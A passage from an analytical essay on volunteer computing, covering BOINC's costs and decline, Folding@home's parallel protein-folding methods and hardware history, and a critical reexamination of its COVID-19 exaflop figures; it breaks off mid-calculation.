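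The $42 million figure is badly out of date. Anderson took the price and performance from a study published in 2010, and they were already old when he used them. Such estimates go out of date quickly. In 2012 he put 10 teraflops from Amazon at $4 million a year, or $400 million per petaflop, almost ten times the $42 million. By NVIDIA's ratings, ten RTX 5090 gaming cards now have a combined peak of about a petaflop at 32 bits.

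The $100,000 is closer to a fixed cost than a price per petaflop, because a project needs a server and an administrator whether it attracts a thousand volunteers or a hundred thousand. In his 2012 talk, Anderson gave the same $100,000 as the cost of 10 teraflops from volunteers, a hundredth as much computing, and his ratio of rental cost to volunteer cost was 40 instead of 420.

Volunteers pay most of the difference, since they buy the computers and pay for the electricity and internet connections. At the average of 133 gigaflops per device, a petaflop takes about 7,500 devices. If computing adds 100 watts to each device's power use for 60% of the time, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, each owner would pay roughly $79 a year. That is about $6.60 a month, slightly more than the $5 that only 5% of people in Anderson's poll were willing to pay. Together the owners would pay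 about $590,000 a year, nearly six times the project's own budget, not counting hardware.

Anderson points out that data centers spend energy on air conditioning, which home computers generally don't need, and that in a cool climate the heat from a home computer helps to warm the house. He concludes that it is unclear whether volunteer computing or data center computing uses less energy overall.

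The comparison also leaves out that a customer who rents a machine knows when it will be available and has some control over who can see the data. Several companies tried to sell computing from BOINC volunteers, and Anderson writes that they generally found buyers did not want to put private data on strangers' home computers.

### Why participation declined

Anderson thinks BOINC had stopped growing by about 2007. In his history he puts its peak at "maybe 700K" computers and its later size at 60,000, though he admits he kept no records. The 60,000 figure is less than half of what BOINC's own counter showed in 2021 or 2026. BOINC clearly shrank, but his figures are best read as recollections.

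BOINC itself caused some of the losses. When SETI@home moved to the new software, Anderson recalls, it went from about 600,000 volunteers to about 300,000. People who had been happy with a screensaver now had a program that looked like a spreadsheet, and to join a project they had to type its web address. Anderson admits that he and his colleagues didn't understand ordinary users well, because the volunteers they heard from were mostly enthusiasts who wanted more settings. Surveys found that most volunteers were middle-aged men working in information technology.

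He also came to doubt his assumption that most people would run BOINC if they knew about it. The software makes a computer hotter and its fan louder, it can raise the electricity bill noticeably, and some people worry about security. In return, the owner gets credit and the satisfaction of helping research.

BOINC also never had publicity like that of SETI@home, which got a year of worldwide attention that its team did nothing to arrange. "Volunteer computing converts publicity to FLOPs," Anderson writes, and he thinks the coverage has to be repeated every year or so. This explanation fits the churn figures well, because a pool whose hosts stay for an average of 100 days shrinks quickly without newcomers. Promotion by companies did not make up for the missing publicity. Sony installed BOINC on its laptops for owners to switch on during setup, which brought IBM's World Community Grid about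 40,000 computers for a while. Intel, HTC and Samsung promoted their own versions, but none produced a significant long-term increase.

Anderson emphasizes what he calls the free-market model, in which he expected projects to compete for volunteers and the public's choices to decide which research got the most computing. But most volunteers stayed with the few projects they had first chosen. Scientists had to set up a server, adapt their programs and advertise, with no guarantee that anyone would join. Few new projects appeared, and the teams running existing ones had little reason to want more competitors.

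To fix this, he launched Science United in 2017. Its volunteers choose areas of science, such as astronomy or medicine, and the system assigns their computers to suitable projects. A new project can then count on some computing power without recruiting anyone. A companion service, BOINC Central, lets scientists submit work without running a server. In *The Dawn of BOINC*, Anderson (2024) described the platform's state as "stagnation" and said that the two services had not had much impact. The free-market model may well explain why so few scientists started projects, but the services' lack of impact makes it less convincing as the main reason for the shortage of volunteers. This evidence is imperfect, since by 2017 hardly anyone was hearing about BOINC.

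Folding@home asked volunteers to put up with the same heat, noise and electricity bills as BOINC, but Anderson writes that it was holding steady while BOINC declined. He says he should have found out what Folding@home was doing right and copied it. He had once tried to bring it onto BOINC. Its director, Vijay Pande, later told him that the project's technical staff had found the software far too complicated and felt that "life is too short to use BOINC."

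## Folding@home before 2020: game consoles and graphics cards

In October 2000, less than a year and a half after SETI@home opened, Stanford chemist Vijay Pande launched Folding@home to study how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most proteins work only once the chain has folded into a particular shape. Misfolding plays a part in Alzheimer's and other diseases. Pande's group wanted to follow folding atom by atom, which no experiment could do. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, trace the idea of using volunteers' computers to Napster, the file-sharing service whose users together held a music library that would have been costly to store and distribute from one place.

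Music files are independent of one another, but the moments in a protein's life are not.

### Why folding looks unsuited to scattered machines

The usual way to simulate a protein is molecular dynamics. A program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, then repeats the calculation from the new positions. Each step covers one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), and no step can start until the previous one is complete. Simulating a protein that folds in 10 microseconds, which is fast for a protein, takes 10 billion steps of one femtosecond.

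*Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (Larson, Snow and colleagues, 2009) estimates that a Pentium III, a common PC processor when the project began, could simulate about one nanosecond per day. At that rate, simulating 10 microseconds would take 27 years. Ten thousand volunteers could not each take one day of the work and run it at the same time, because each day's simulation starts from the atom positions at the end of the previous day.

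Dividing the simulated atoms among processors helps a little, but at the time it stopped helping beyond tens or hundreds of processors, even on a fast network, and volunteers' homes had no such network. The longest simulation of this kind covered one microsecond and took months on a supercomputer.

### Many short runs instead of one long one

Michael Shirts and Pande found a way around this by considering how a protein spends those 10 microseconds. In the simplest case, it has two states, unfolded and folded, with an energy barrier between them. The unfolded chain jiggles until a chance movement carries it over the barrier. It spends nearly all the time waiting for that movement, and the crossing itself may take only nanoseconds. A chain that has been unfolded for 9 microseconds has the same chance of folding in the next nanosecond as one that has just started.

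Many machines can therefore share the waiting. If a protein folds at an average rate *k*, the time until a single simulation folds has the probability distribution

P₁(t) = k e^(−kt)

and the average wait is 1/*k*. Now start *M* independent simulations. The chance that one of them is still unfolded at time *t* is e^(−kt), so the chance that all of them are is e^(−Mkt). The distribution of the time until the first one folds is

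P_M(t) = Mk e^(−Mkt)

This is the same curve with a rate *M* times higher. If 1/*k* is 10 microseconds, the first folding among 1,000 machines will occur after each has simulated an average of 10 nanoseconds. That takes 10 days, compared with 27 years on one machine. The total amount of computing is the same, but the machines can do it in parallel.

Researchers can also let all the simulations finish and count how many times the protein folded. Larson and colleagues give the example of 10,000 runs of 10 nanoseconds each. The protein should fold in about one run in 1,000, or 10 runs in total. Ten foldings in 100 microseconds of combined simulation gives a folding rate of one per 10 microseconds, though with so few events the estimate could easily be off by a third.

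The speedup from adding machines is limited because every successful run still has to cross the barrier. If the crossing takes about one nanosecond, machines beyond the first 10,000 or so do little to speed up the study of a protein that folds in 10 microseconds, though they can be used to study other proteins.

An early test used a small fragment of protein called a beta hairpin. On a cluster of 100 processors, Pande's group simulated it folding more than 20 times and predicted a folding time of 4.7 microseconds, give or take 2. The measured time was 6 microseconds. The prediction for a simple helix was less accurate, at 50 nanoseconds, give or take 50, against a measured 150.

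### Several barriers, and Markov state models

Many proteins pause in intermediate shapes on the way to the folded one, and then *M* simulations no longer give a speedup of *M*. Suppose a protein waits 10 microseconds on average at one barrier and another 0.5 microseconds at the next. A single simulation takes 10.5 microseconds on average. If S(t) is the chance that it has not yet folded at time *t*, the average time until the first of *M* simulations folds is

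⟨t_M⟩ = ∫₀^∞ S(t)^M dt

For 100 simulations this gives about 0.32 microseconds, a speedup of 33, but for 1,000 simulations the speedup is only about 114. With so many runs, some are sure to cross the slow barrier almost at once, but they still need time to cross the other barrier. The loss of speedup is greater when the two waiting times are closer.

Shirts and Pande showed that dead ends, by contrast, can raise the speedup above *M*. A single simulation can spend a long time in a misfolded shape that doesn't lead to the folded state, but among many runs a few will avoid it.

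To handle successive barriers, they connected the simulations loosely. As soon as one simulation crossed a barrier, the server restarted all the others from the shape that simulation had reached. This gave the full speedup of *M* at each barrier. To detect a crossing, the server looked for a spike in the variation of the protein's energy, which each PC reported after every 100 picoseconds of simulated time. Larson and colleagues called recognizing these crossings the most difficult scientific issue in the method and acknowledged that a clear spike might not always appear.

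From 2004, Pande's group developed a different approach, the Markov state model, which lets the runs stay independent. Researchers group similar shapes from all the runs into states. They count how often a protein in one state has moved to each of the others after a fixed interval, called the lag time, and use the counts to estimate a table of probabilities, **T**. If **p** lists the fraction of proteins in each state now, the fractions after *n* lag times are **p** **T**^*n*.

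No single run has to cover the whole route from state A to C, because the model can join runs that go from A to B with others that go from B to C. The researchers can also see which transitions are poorly sampled and start new runs there. The method assumes that where the protein goes next depends only on its present state. If the lag time is too short or the states are too broad, that assumption fails and the predicted folding time is wrong.

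Voelz and his collaborators used such a model to study NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids that folds in about a millisecond, a hundred times longer than the 10 microseconds in the examples above. They sorted its shapes into 100,000 small groups and built models with lag times from 1 to 32 nanoseconds. At lag times beyond about 10 nanoseconds, the predicted folding time leveled off at around a millisecond, close to the experimental value, which is good evidence that the lag time was long enough. But the researchers saw only a few complete foldings and inferred most of the routes from overlapping pieces.

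A Folding@home run is usually split into a chain of work units, each starting where the last one ended. A slow computer delays only the run it is working on. Fast hardware is still valuable because adding more computers increases the number of runs, not their length.

### The PlayStation 3 petaflop

In 2006, Folding@home set out to reach a petaflop with processors designed for video games. It released a program for ATI graphics cards that October and one for Sony's PlayStation 3 console the following March. About 200,000 PCs were then supplying roughly a quarter of a petaflop, according to Sony Computer Entertainment's *Playstation®3 Helps Folding@home Become the First Distributed Computing Network* (2007).

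Sony made the console project possible by helping to write the software and putting an icon for it in the console's menu, so an owner could join with a click. Owners could also set the software to run automatically when the console was idle, but this option was off by default. Because every PlayStation 3 had the same processor, a single program could run on all of them, whereas SETI@home had needed 86 versions.

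Folding@home had hoped for about 20 gigaflops per console, which would make a petaflop from 50,000 consoles. It nearly announced the record within days of the launch. Gizmodo's *PS3 Folding@Home TFLOP Rating Demoted by 50%, PFLOPS Still Possible* reported that the published total was approaching a petaflop, with about 30,000 consoles running, when the staff cut their estimate of each console's speed by about half. The consoles were doing the same work as before, but the total depended on an estimate of how many operations that work contained, even in native FLOPS, the more cautious of the project's two units.

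Folding@home passed a petaflop on 16 September 2007. ABC News' *Folding@Home Protein Project Hits a Petaflop* lists 804 teraflops from consoles, 163 from Windows PCs and 43 from graphics cards, so consoles supplied 80%. A week later the consoles alone passed a petaflop, with 1,020 teraflops from 41,145 active machines, according to PlayStation Blog's *Folding@home Petaflop Barrier Crossed (Update)* (2007).

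Software had as much to do with this as recruitment. In an earlier PlayStation Blog post, *Folding@home Petaflop Barrier Crossed*, Sony wrote that the consoles' total had gone from 450 to 800 teraflops after an update that got more work out of each one. The average console's output rose about 45%, from 17 gigaflops in April to 25 in late September. The rest of the increase presumably came from more consoles.

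No computer had sustained a petaflop before. Anderson also says that volunteers reached it before supercomputers did. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list, IBM's BlueGene/L, scored 0.28 petaflops, but on the Linpack benchmark, so the comparison is rough.

The number of active consoles was also approximate. Folding@home counted a console as active if it had returned a work unit in the past two days, and warned that such counts were best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. A work unit took about eight hours, so that a console left on overnight could finish one. Nearly 600,000 PlayStation 3 users had registered by then, but only about 7% were active. At the project's estimate of 200 watts each, 41,145 consoles running together would draw 8.2 megawatts.

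### Graphics cards overtake the consoles

Graphics cards were faster than consoles from the start, but few people used them for folding until 2008, when Folding@home released a second version of its graphics software, which also ran on NVIDIA cards. The table below uses native figures that volunteers copied from the project's statistics page into two forum threads. The figures for the first and last dates come from *Overall F@H Stats Graph?*, and those for the middle date come from #64-Lux and s12a in *Highwater Mark*.

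| Date | Type of device | Active processors | Teraflops | Gigaflops each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2007 | Graphics cards | 961 | 57 | 59 |
| | PlayStation 3 | 34,694 | 593 | 17 |
| | PC processors | 235,688 | 254 | 1.1 |
| 2008 | Graphics cards | 17,500 | 1,925 | 110 |
| | PlayStation 3 | 44,941 | 1,267 | 28 |
| | PC processors | 267,793 | 295 | 1.1 |
| 2009–10 | Graphics cards | 18,751 | 2,096 | 112 |
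| | PlayStation 3 | 30,672 | 865 | 28 |
| | PC processors | 267,079 | 288 | 1.1 |

In the 2008 figures, graphics cards were 5% of the active processors and supplied 55% of the computing. Graphics cards and consoles together were 19% of the processors and supplied 92% of the computing, while PC processors supplied less than a tenth. The 19% figure was probably too high, because Folding@home later found that it had been counting PCs with several processors as if they had one.

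A pool's computing power therefore depends more on how many of its machines have a fast graphics chip, and whether the project has software that can use it, than on the total number of machines. Between April 2007 and the 2008 snapshot, the number of active processors rose by 22% while computing power nearly quadrupled.

FLOPS understate what the slower machines contributed. The early software for graphics cards could run only a narrow range of simulations, mostly ones that treat the water around a protein as a smooth medium instead of as separate molecules. Consoles could run more kinds, and ordinary processors could run almost anything the scientists needed. Folding@home took this into account when awarding points, so a console earned fewer points than its speed alone would have justified.

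Graphics-card owners also looked more committed at first, though most of the difference was probably due to their software being only a few months old. A forum post titled *Folding@Home GPU Client Has Surpassed the PS3 Client* reported that 40% of those who had tried the graphics software were still active, compared with 7% for the console version. By 2009–10, only about 6% of the graphics cards ever registered were active, compared with 3% of the consoles.

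In February 2009 the project reached five native petaflops, which Beberg and Pande (2009), in *Folding@home*, described as a sustained rate. In the 2009–10 snapshot, the total had fallen by more than a third, to 3.2 petaflops.

### Memory errors on 20,000 graphics cards

Relying on graphics cards risked wrong answers. Most cards made for games lacked the error-correcting memory used in scientific computers, because games can tolerate an occasional memory error that may only discolor a pixel for one frame. Folding@home was especially exposed because it normally sent each work unit to a single machine and had no second answer to compare.

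Haque and Pande (2009), in *Hard Data on Soft Errors*, measured the problem by sending volunteers a memory test along with their usual work. The program wrote known patterns into part of a card's memory, usually 64 megabytes, and checked whether they had changed. The most sensitive test wrote one pattern to every twentieth location and the opposite pattern twice to all the others, to see whether writing to some cells disturbed their neighbors. More than 20,000 cards ran the program, completing 4.6 billion rounds of testing.

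About two-thirds of the cards showed errors. Among cards that completed at least 300,000 test rounds, a third never failed, and most of the others failed about two rounds in 100,000. A full round took one to five seconds, so a typical error-prone card would fail about once every 14 to 70 hours of continuous testing. About 2% failed far more often and were probably defective.

Overclocking explained very little of the difference in error rates between cards, although slightly more than half of them ran above their rated speed. Time of day, which Haque and Pande used as a stand-in for room temperature, also explained very little. The design of the chip mattered much more. About 90% of cards with NVIDIA's newer GT200 chip never reported an error, which implies that more than four in five of the older cards reported at least one.

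In the researchers' laboratory tests, one consumer card and eight of NVIDIA's professional Tesla boards ran without any errors. If Tesla boards were as error-prone as volunteers' cards, the chance of all eight running without errors would be about 1 in 6,600. But the test machines also had steady power and controlled temperatures, so the result could reflect better hardware, better conditions, or both.

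It remained unclear whether the errors damaged the science. Simulations were not much more likely to crash on cards with memory errors, but the client did not report every crash, and a wrong number does not always cause a crash. Haque and Pande concluded that reliable computing on consumer cards was possible if programmers took care. They recommended building memory tests into scientific software and suggested repeating calculations to catch errors in the chip itself.

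### Toward 100 petaflops

Sony ended the console program in November 2012, and Folding@home lost the consoles because it could not reach them without the company. The project could absorb the loss because graphics cards by then supplied 87% of its x86-equivalent computing. In May 2016 the project announced that it was approaching 100 x86-equivalent petaflops, and Folding@home's *Project Timeline* records that it later passed that mark. At the usual ratio of about two x86-equivalent petaflops to one native petaflop, 100 x86-equivalent petaflops is around 50 native petaflops, about ten times the five native petaflops of 2009.

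It did this without a growing user base. By January 2020, weeks before COVID-19 brought a rush of new volunteers, Folding@home was down to about 30,000 users.

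## Folding@home during COVID-19: how the pool grew and shrank

On 27 February 2020, Folding@home announced that it would study the new coronavirus and asked the public to lend it their computers. Greg Bowman, a former student of Pande's, now ran the project from Washington University in St. Louis. By 10 March, Folding@home was running its first coronavirus simulations in full production. They covered potential drug targets in the virus and in the related virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak, and how both attach to human cells.

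More than 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks, according to Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* (2021). The project's published totals rose as follows.

| Date in 2020 | Native petaflops | X86-equivalent petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | 474 | 958 |
| 25 March | 768 | 1,500 |
| 12 April | – | 2,430 |

Folding@home announced on Twitter at 1:55 p.m. on 25 March that it had reached an exaflop, according to Merritt's *Virus War Goes Viral*, an article on NVIDIA's blog. The project's announcements don't reliably show which day the pool passed that mark. In the forum thread *F@H OS Stats*, a volunteer posting as TomJohnson noted that the project's statistics page had changed format overnight and its total had jumped from 99 to 958 x86-equivalent petaflops. The pool cannot have grown almost tenfold in one night, so perhaps the old page was out of date or the new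 one counted differently.

The number of participants is also unclear. GameDaily's *Coronavirus research gets a boost from gaming PCs with Folding@home* (2020) reports that around the time of the exaflop, Bowman counted over 356,000 NVIDIA graphics chips, 79,000 from AMD and 593,000 ordinary processors, a total of 1.03 million. Merritt wrote that more than a million computers were on the network. If he was using the same sum, he counted each gaming PC twice, once for its processor and once for its graphics card.

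The project's own scientists also report that it grew from about 30,000 devices to over a million in less than three months (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*). On 25 June, Strait (2020), in *Folding@home's fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer*, reported over 4 million devices "to date." That total presumably includes devices that had already left, so, like SETI@home's membership total, it is the least useful figure for estimating computing power.

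### Why people joined

Zimmerman and colleagues write that many people felt helpless in the pandemic and were drawn to the chance to do something. Merritt reports that one supporter told Bowman that folding had improved their mental state. Taking part also required very little of people stuck at home. A commenter replying below Hackaday's *Behind the Scenes of Folding@Home* (2020) said joining took two clicks, and one reader reckoned that two weeks without driving had easily made up for the electricity.

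A pre-pandemic study of more than 400 active Folding@home participants found that most wanted to contribute to research, and many had friends or relatives with one of the diseases the project investigated. COVID-19 gave almost everyone a similar connection at once. But the study covered the small group that had stayed with the project through its quiet years, and people who joined in March 2020 may have had other reasons.

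On 13 March, NVIDIA asked its Twitter followers to donate unused graphics power and linked to a Reddit forum for PC gamers. "That helped a lot," Bowman said, according to IPS News' *Folding@Home had settled into a low-profile niche. Then came COVID-19*. Gamers were the right audience because their PCs have the kind of graphics cards that do most of the project's computing.

Competition helped too. The hardware site AnandTech challenged its rival to a race in *Help Fight COVID-19 and Tom's Hardware*, which listed beating Tom's Hardware ahead of helping humanity. According to *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (StefanR5R, 2026), AnandTech's team had 1,481 active members on 19 April, a record that still stood in 2026. Small prizes also attracted people. A developer offered about $20 in the cryptocurrency Tezos to whichever of its users contributed most. Twenty groups took part, and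 donations raised the prize to about $600.

IPS News also attributes part of the growth to the closure of SETI@home, which left tens of thousands of volunteers looking for a new project. They can't have added much computing power, because all of SETI@home's remaining computers together had supplied about 600 teraflops, less than a thousandth of an exaflop.

Folding@home's growth depended on its software as well as on the emergency and the publicity. The project had spent more than a decade developing software for the hardware that gamers owned, so it could use their graphics cards as soon as they offered them. Rosetta@home was also working on the coronavirus, but it could not use graphics chips, and all of BOINC's projects together reached only 41.5 petaflops that year.

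### Computers that were not in people's homes

Some of the pool was not consumer equipment in the ordinary sense. In the best-known case, CoreWeave, then the largest American miner of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, redirected 6,000 of its graphics cards to Folding@home. Miners earned currency by running repetitive calculations, mostly on such cards.

CoinDesk's *Thousands of These Computers Were Mining Cryptocurrency* reports that CoreWeave's 6,000 graphics cards doubled the power of the entire network. The same article makes the smaller claim that CoreWeave supplied over half of the computing for the coronavirus work alone. Either claim could have been true early in March, when the pool was small, but not for long. At the peak that Zimmerman and colleagues describe, about 280,000 graphics cards were running, and CoreWeave's would have been about 2% of them. Its share of the computing may have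 been somewhat higher if a professional miner's cards were faster than the average volunteer's.

CoreWeave's figures also suggest how many graphics cards people will run for money. Its co-founder Brian Venturo said that the 6,000 cards supplied about 0.2% of Ethereum's computing power and earned roughly $3,600 a day, or 60 cents each. The whole Ethereum network therefore had the computing power of about 3 million such cards, more than ten times as many as Folding@home had at its peak. Some miners used specialized chips that cannot simulate proteins, so the real number of cards was lower. Still, a small daily payment probably brought in several times as many graphics cards as the pandemic did, all with their owners' consent.

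Public institutions also contributed. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lent about 10,000 processor cores from its main data center, on machines it had been about to retire, according to HPCwire's *CERN Joins Folding@home's Crowdsourced Computing Battle Against COVID-19* (2020). Other computing sites that serve its Large Hadron Collider completed almost twice as many work units as CERN did. If those sites completed as many work units per core as CERN, the physicists' total was about 30,000 cores, or 0.6% of the 4.8 million in the pool at its peak. Together, they were the 27th-biggest contributor by 1 May, up from 87th on 21 April.

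Strait adds that Spain's professional soccer league lent a supercomputer it normally used to catch illegal broadcasts, since there were no matches. Washington University installed the client on office desktops whose users were working from home. NVIDIA offered a ready-made package of the software for companies and supercomputing centers with large clusters.

Folding@home keeps its volunteers anonymous, and the published counts don't divide the pool by type of owner. The figures that TomJohnson copied contain slight evidence of server hardware. The average processor had three cores on the old statistics page and nearly eight on the new one. Newcomers with big servers could explain the increase, but so could a change in how the page counted cores.

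The great majority of Folding@home's graphics cards were probably in private PCs. Merritt describes a consortium, organized by the US Department of Energy, that pooled 16 supercomputers for COVID-19 research. Together they had just over 36,000 NVIDIA graphics chips. Even if institutions had lent Folding@home that many, they would have supplied only about a tenth of the 356,000 NVIDIA chips that Bowman counted. However, a data-center chip does more work than an old gaming card, so the institutional share of useful computing could have been larger than a tenth.

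Some large contributors also came and went quickly. In the forum thread *Statistics (not the usual...)*, a volunteer posting as VAcharonD1 attributed a peak in points on 20 March to very large resources that someone had added and soon removed. The project's website counted any processor that had returned a work unit in the past 50 days, so the April total could still have included a data center that helped for one weekend.

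Most of the companies that Folding@home thanked at the end of 2020 had helped with the project's own servers and storage. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco, VMware and the antivirus company Avast supported the servers, and Pure Storage, Seagate and Micron provided storage. This equipment added little or nothing to the exaflop count, but the volunteers' computers could not have done much without it.

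### More volunteers than work

Folding@home had six servers, at Washington University and partner sites, that sent out work units and stored the results. They were built for about 30,000 participants. Bowman told IPS News that they easily handled a three- to fivefold increase. At twenty times the normal traffic, they could not write incoming results to disk fast enough, and for a time the project stopped sending out work.

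In mid-March, the site administrator Joe_H explained the shortage of work units to impatient volunteers in the forum thread *COVID-19* (2020). Requests for work had risen more than tenfold in a week, and the servers were sending out a little over 50,000 units an hour. If 400,000 devices were requesting work, each would have received a unit every eight hours on average. Zimmerman and colleagues say that a unit took from tens of minutes to a few days to complete, depending on the hardware and the protein. A graphics card that finished in two hours would have been idle for the other six.

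The fastest hardware therefore lost the most. One volunteer with an RTX 2070, a recent gaming card, wrote that his computer had worked for six hours and then sat idle for almost a day. Another removed the software until the problem was over, to avoid burdening the servers.

Adding servers did not solve this at first. A forum moderator quoted by Hackaday said that every time the project doubled its server resources, the number of people trying to help quadrupled. The scientists could not simply buy more machines, because most of their research grants excluded spending on equipment and infrastructure. Help came mainly from donors. A volunteer's post in *New servers, worldwide* lists five new servers on Microsoft's cloud and one from Oracle, but another participant observed that the volunteers still had more capacity than the servers did.

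Storage was the next problem. On 14 April, Bowman tweeted that about 6 terabytes of results were arriving every hour, as quoted in *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* (Thubron, 2020). That is 144 terabytes a day, or a steady 13 gigabits per second, about 500 times the 25 megabits per second with which SETI@home had caused trouble at Berkeley. Bowman's team had to take time away from preparing new simulations to move old data off the servers. Preparing simulations was also a bottleneck, because it needed specialists, whom extra volunteers could not replace.

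The servers eventually improved a great deal. AWS's *Crowdsourcing a cure for COVID-19* describes a single cloud machine, donated by Amazon, that later in 2020 could create and send out up to 16,000 work units an hour. Four such machines could have handled more work units than the project's whole server network could in mid-March. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also awarded an emergency grant for better servers and networking software. The stated aim was to use more of the computing that volunteers were donating.

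The pool's installed capacity was well above its useful output, at least in the first weeks. A card that had completed one work unit and then waited a day for the next still counted as fully active. VAcharonD1 wrote in April that the published total showed what Folding@home could do, and that only the points showed how much it was actually doing. Zimmerman and colleagues later used a three-day window instead of the website's longer one and estimated the peak at 1.01 exaflops, less than half the total announced in April.

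### What the simulations produced

The main result was a set of simulations of the virus's proteins in motion, covering a total of 0.1 seconds of simulated time. A typical study at the time covered a few microseconds of one protein. Divided equally among the 280,000 graphics cards at the peak, the total comes to about 360 nanoseconds per card.

Much of the effort went into the spike, the protein that the virus uses to attach to human cells. The spike has three parts that can bind to a cell, which are covered until it opens. Experiments had produced still images of the spike open and closed. In the simulations it often opened much wider than in those images, one part at a time. The wider opening exposes a place on the spike that is buried in all the still images, which explained how an antibody called CR3022 could bind there.

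This discovery also relied on Microsoft's cloud, where Zimmerman and colleagues first simulated the spike in 22 rounds of 22 runs. Each run covered 40 nanoseconds, for a total of 19 microseconds. After each round, a program picked the most promising shapes as starting points for the next. Every round had to wait for the one before, which suits a data center better than volunteers' PCs. The team then sent a varied selection of the shapes to Folding@home, whose volunteers added more than a millisecond of simulation, over fifty times the cloud total. The added data gave reliable estimates of how often each shape occurs.

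The researchers also compared the spikes of three coronaviruses. In the simulations, the spike of the 2003 SARS virus was open most often, that of the COVID-19 virus was open less often, and that of a much milder virus never opened far enough to bind. They suggest that a more open spike may go with a deadlier virus, but with only three viruses compared, this remains a hypothesis.

The second main result was a catalog of "cryptic" pockets, hollows that appear only as a protein moves, so still images of it don't show them. A drug molecule might fit into one and stop the protein from working. The project reported over 50. Its year-end review places them all in the coronavirus's own proteins, but the scientific paper lists 43 there and 9 in human proteins involved in the disease. Some may be duplicates, since the list includes several proteins twice, once alone and once as part of a larger group.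 One of the more promising pockets is in Nsp16, a protein that helps the virus evade the immune system. The same pocket is found in the viruses that cause SARS and MERS but not in similar human proteins, so a drug aimed at it might work against several coronaviruses with few side effects.

Finding a pocket in a simulation is only an early step toward a drug. Folding@home's closest link to drug development was the COVID Moonshot, an international effort to design a patent-free antiviral pill or other treatment. Its target was the main protease, an enzyme that cuts one of the virus's long proteins into working pieces. Chemists around the world submitted more than 13,000 designs, far more than anyone could afford to make. Folding@home's volunteers ran simulations to predict which designs were likely to bind best to the enzyme, and laboratories then made and tested the leading ones.

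According to AWS, the first round of simulations took three weeks, ending on 16 August 2020, and covered just over 1,000 molecules. The second covered more than 6,000 in under two weeks. By then, laboratories had tested 1,000 designs from the wider effort and found more than 60 promising compounds. At the end of the year, the Moonshot was running its first animal tests.

After talking to people in the industry, Venturo had estimated a 2% to 5% chance that Folding@home's work would lead to a marketed drug. By the end of 2020, the project had not produced a treatment for patients. Its simulations have had other uses. A team at Microsoft trained an AI model on Folding@home's data to imitate such simulations with a fraction of the computing power, according to Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026).

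### From exaflops back to petaflops

In 2020, Bowman hoped that the newcomers would stay to work on cancer and other diseases. Kirk Pearson, who has kept a list of volunteer computing projects for more than a decade, told IPS News that many would leave once COVID-19 was out of the headlines. He said discoveries can take years, and people lose interest when they see no quick result. Later in 2020, AWS put the number of volunteers at just over 200,000.

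Pearson was right. On 31 October 2025, Folding@home's computing power was 24.8 x86-equivalent petaflops, about 1/98 of the April 2020 figure. At a steady rate, that would mean halving every ten months, though the decline was probably steepest at the start. Some of the hardware had been available only because of the lockdown, and then soccer resumed and office workers went back to their desks. Private owners were still paying for the electricity, and one Hackaday reader had quit folding once before because of the bills.

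The hundredfold drop may overstate the loss of computing power. Folding@home calculated its 2020 totals as if every graphics card ran at 1.67 native teraflops, regardless of age. If its statistics page still uses that figure, the 12.9 native petaflops it showed in October 2025 would mean fewer than 8,000 cards, and modern cards are many times faster than that. The number of machines would then have fallen about as much as the published total, but their combined computing power would have fallen less.

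Team AnandTech's records fit this explanation. Its daily count of active members peaked at 1,481 in April 2020, but its best month for points was January 2024, when StefanR5R lists 83 active users. A small number of dedicated owners with new graphics cards can evidently earn more points than a much larger group, though points do not measure operations and one team of hardware enthusiasts is hardly typical.

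It is also hard to tell whether the pool is now smaller than it was before the pandemic. Zimmerman and colleagues wrote that their computing power had grown around a hundredfold. Since it peaked at 1.01 exaflops, it would have started at about 10 petaflops, which is less than the 24.8 petaflops of October 2025. But the old statistics page showed 99 petaflops just before it changed format, and if that was the level before the pandemic, the project had lost three quarters of its power by October 2025. The 99 petaflops probably included some of the first pandemic volunteers, since the page listed more than 110,000 processors and the project had started the year with about 30,000 devices.

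Folding@home's new-year message for 2026 gives no newer total. It describes continuing work on cancer and Ebola, and a chaotic year in which the US government cut some of the researchers' grants and threatened others. The October 2025 pool, measured in native petaflops, was slightly smaller than BOINC's August 2026 pool of 15.2 petaflops, although the two estimate their totals differently.

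## What Folding@home's exaflop figure counts

Published figures for Folding@home's 2020 peak are 1.01, 1.5 and 2.43 exaflops. The first is from a paper by Zimmerman and colleagues, and the project published the other two on 25 March and 12 April. All three are estimates in x86-equivalent FLOPS. Volunteers' machines contact the servers only at the start and end of a work unit, so Folding@home counted the devices of each kind that had recently returned work and multiplied each count by an assumed speed for that kind.

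### Three days or fifty

Most of the difference between the figures comes from how long a device stayed in the count after its last result. The website kept it for 50 days, which Zimmerman and colleagues attribute to "historical reasons". They used three days for their paper.

A 50-day window overstates the size of even a steady pool. If hosts stay for 100 days on average, as Anderson reported for BOINC, about 1% of the pool leaves each day. The count still includes hosts that left in the past 50 days, so it is about 1.5 times the pool's true size. A three-day window overstates the same pool by about 3%.

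The error was worse during the surge. The window for the 12 April total began on 22 February, five days before Folding@home announced its coronavirus work, so nobody who joined in response could have dropped off the list yet. Someone who completed one work unit in early March and then uninstalled the client still counted in full. The published total was therefore close to a count of everyone who had helped with COVID-19.

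*Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduces the website's table for 25 March, which lists 435,563 graphics cards and 4.63 million processor cores. At the same average speed per card, 2.43 exaflops in April would imply about 680,000 cards. Zimmerman and colleagues counted about 280,000 cards at the three-day peak. They do not date that peak, but it included 4.8 million cores, more than the website had counted over a longer window by 25 March. If both counts treated cores in the same way, the peak came after that date.

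A three-day window also causes errors. It excludes a slow computer that needs four days to finish a work unit, and it counts a PC that ran for one evening as if it had run for all three days.

### Rebuilding the estimate

Zimmerman and colleagues credit each graphics card with 3.53 x86-equivalent teraflops and each processor core with 0.0127. With their rounded counts, the sum is:

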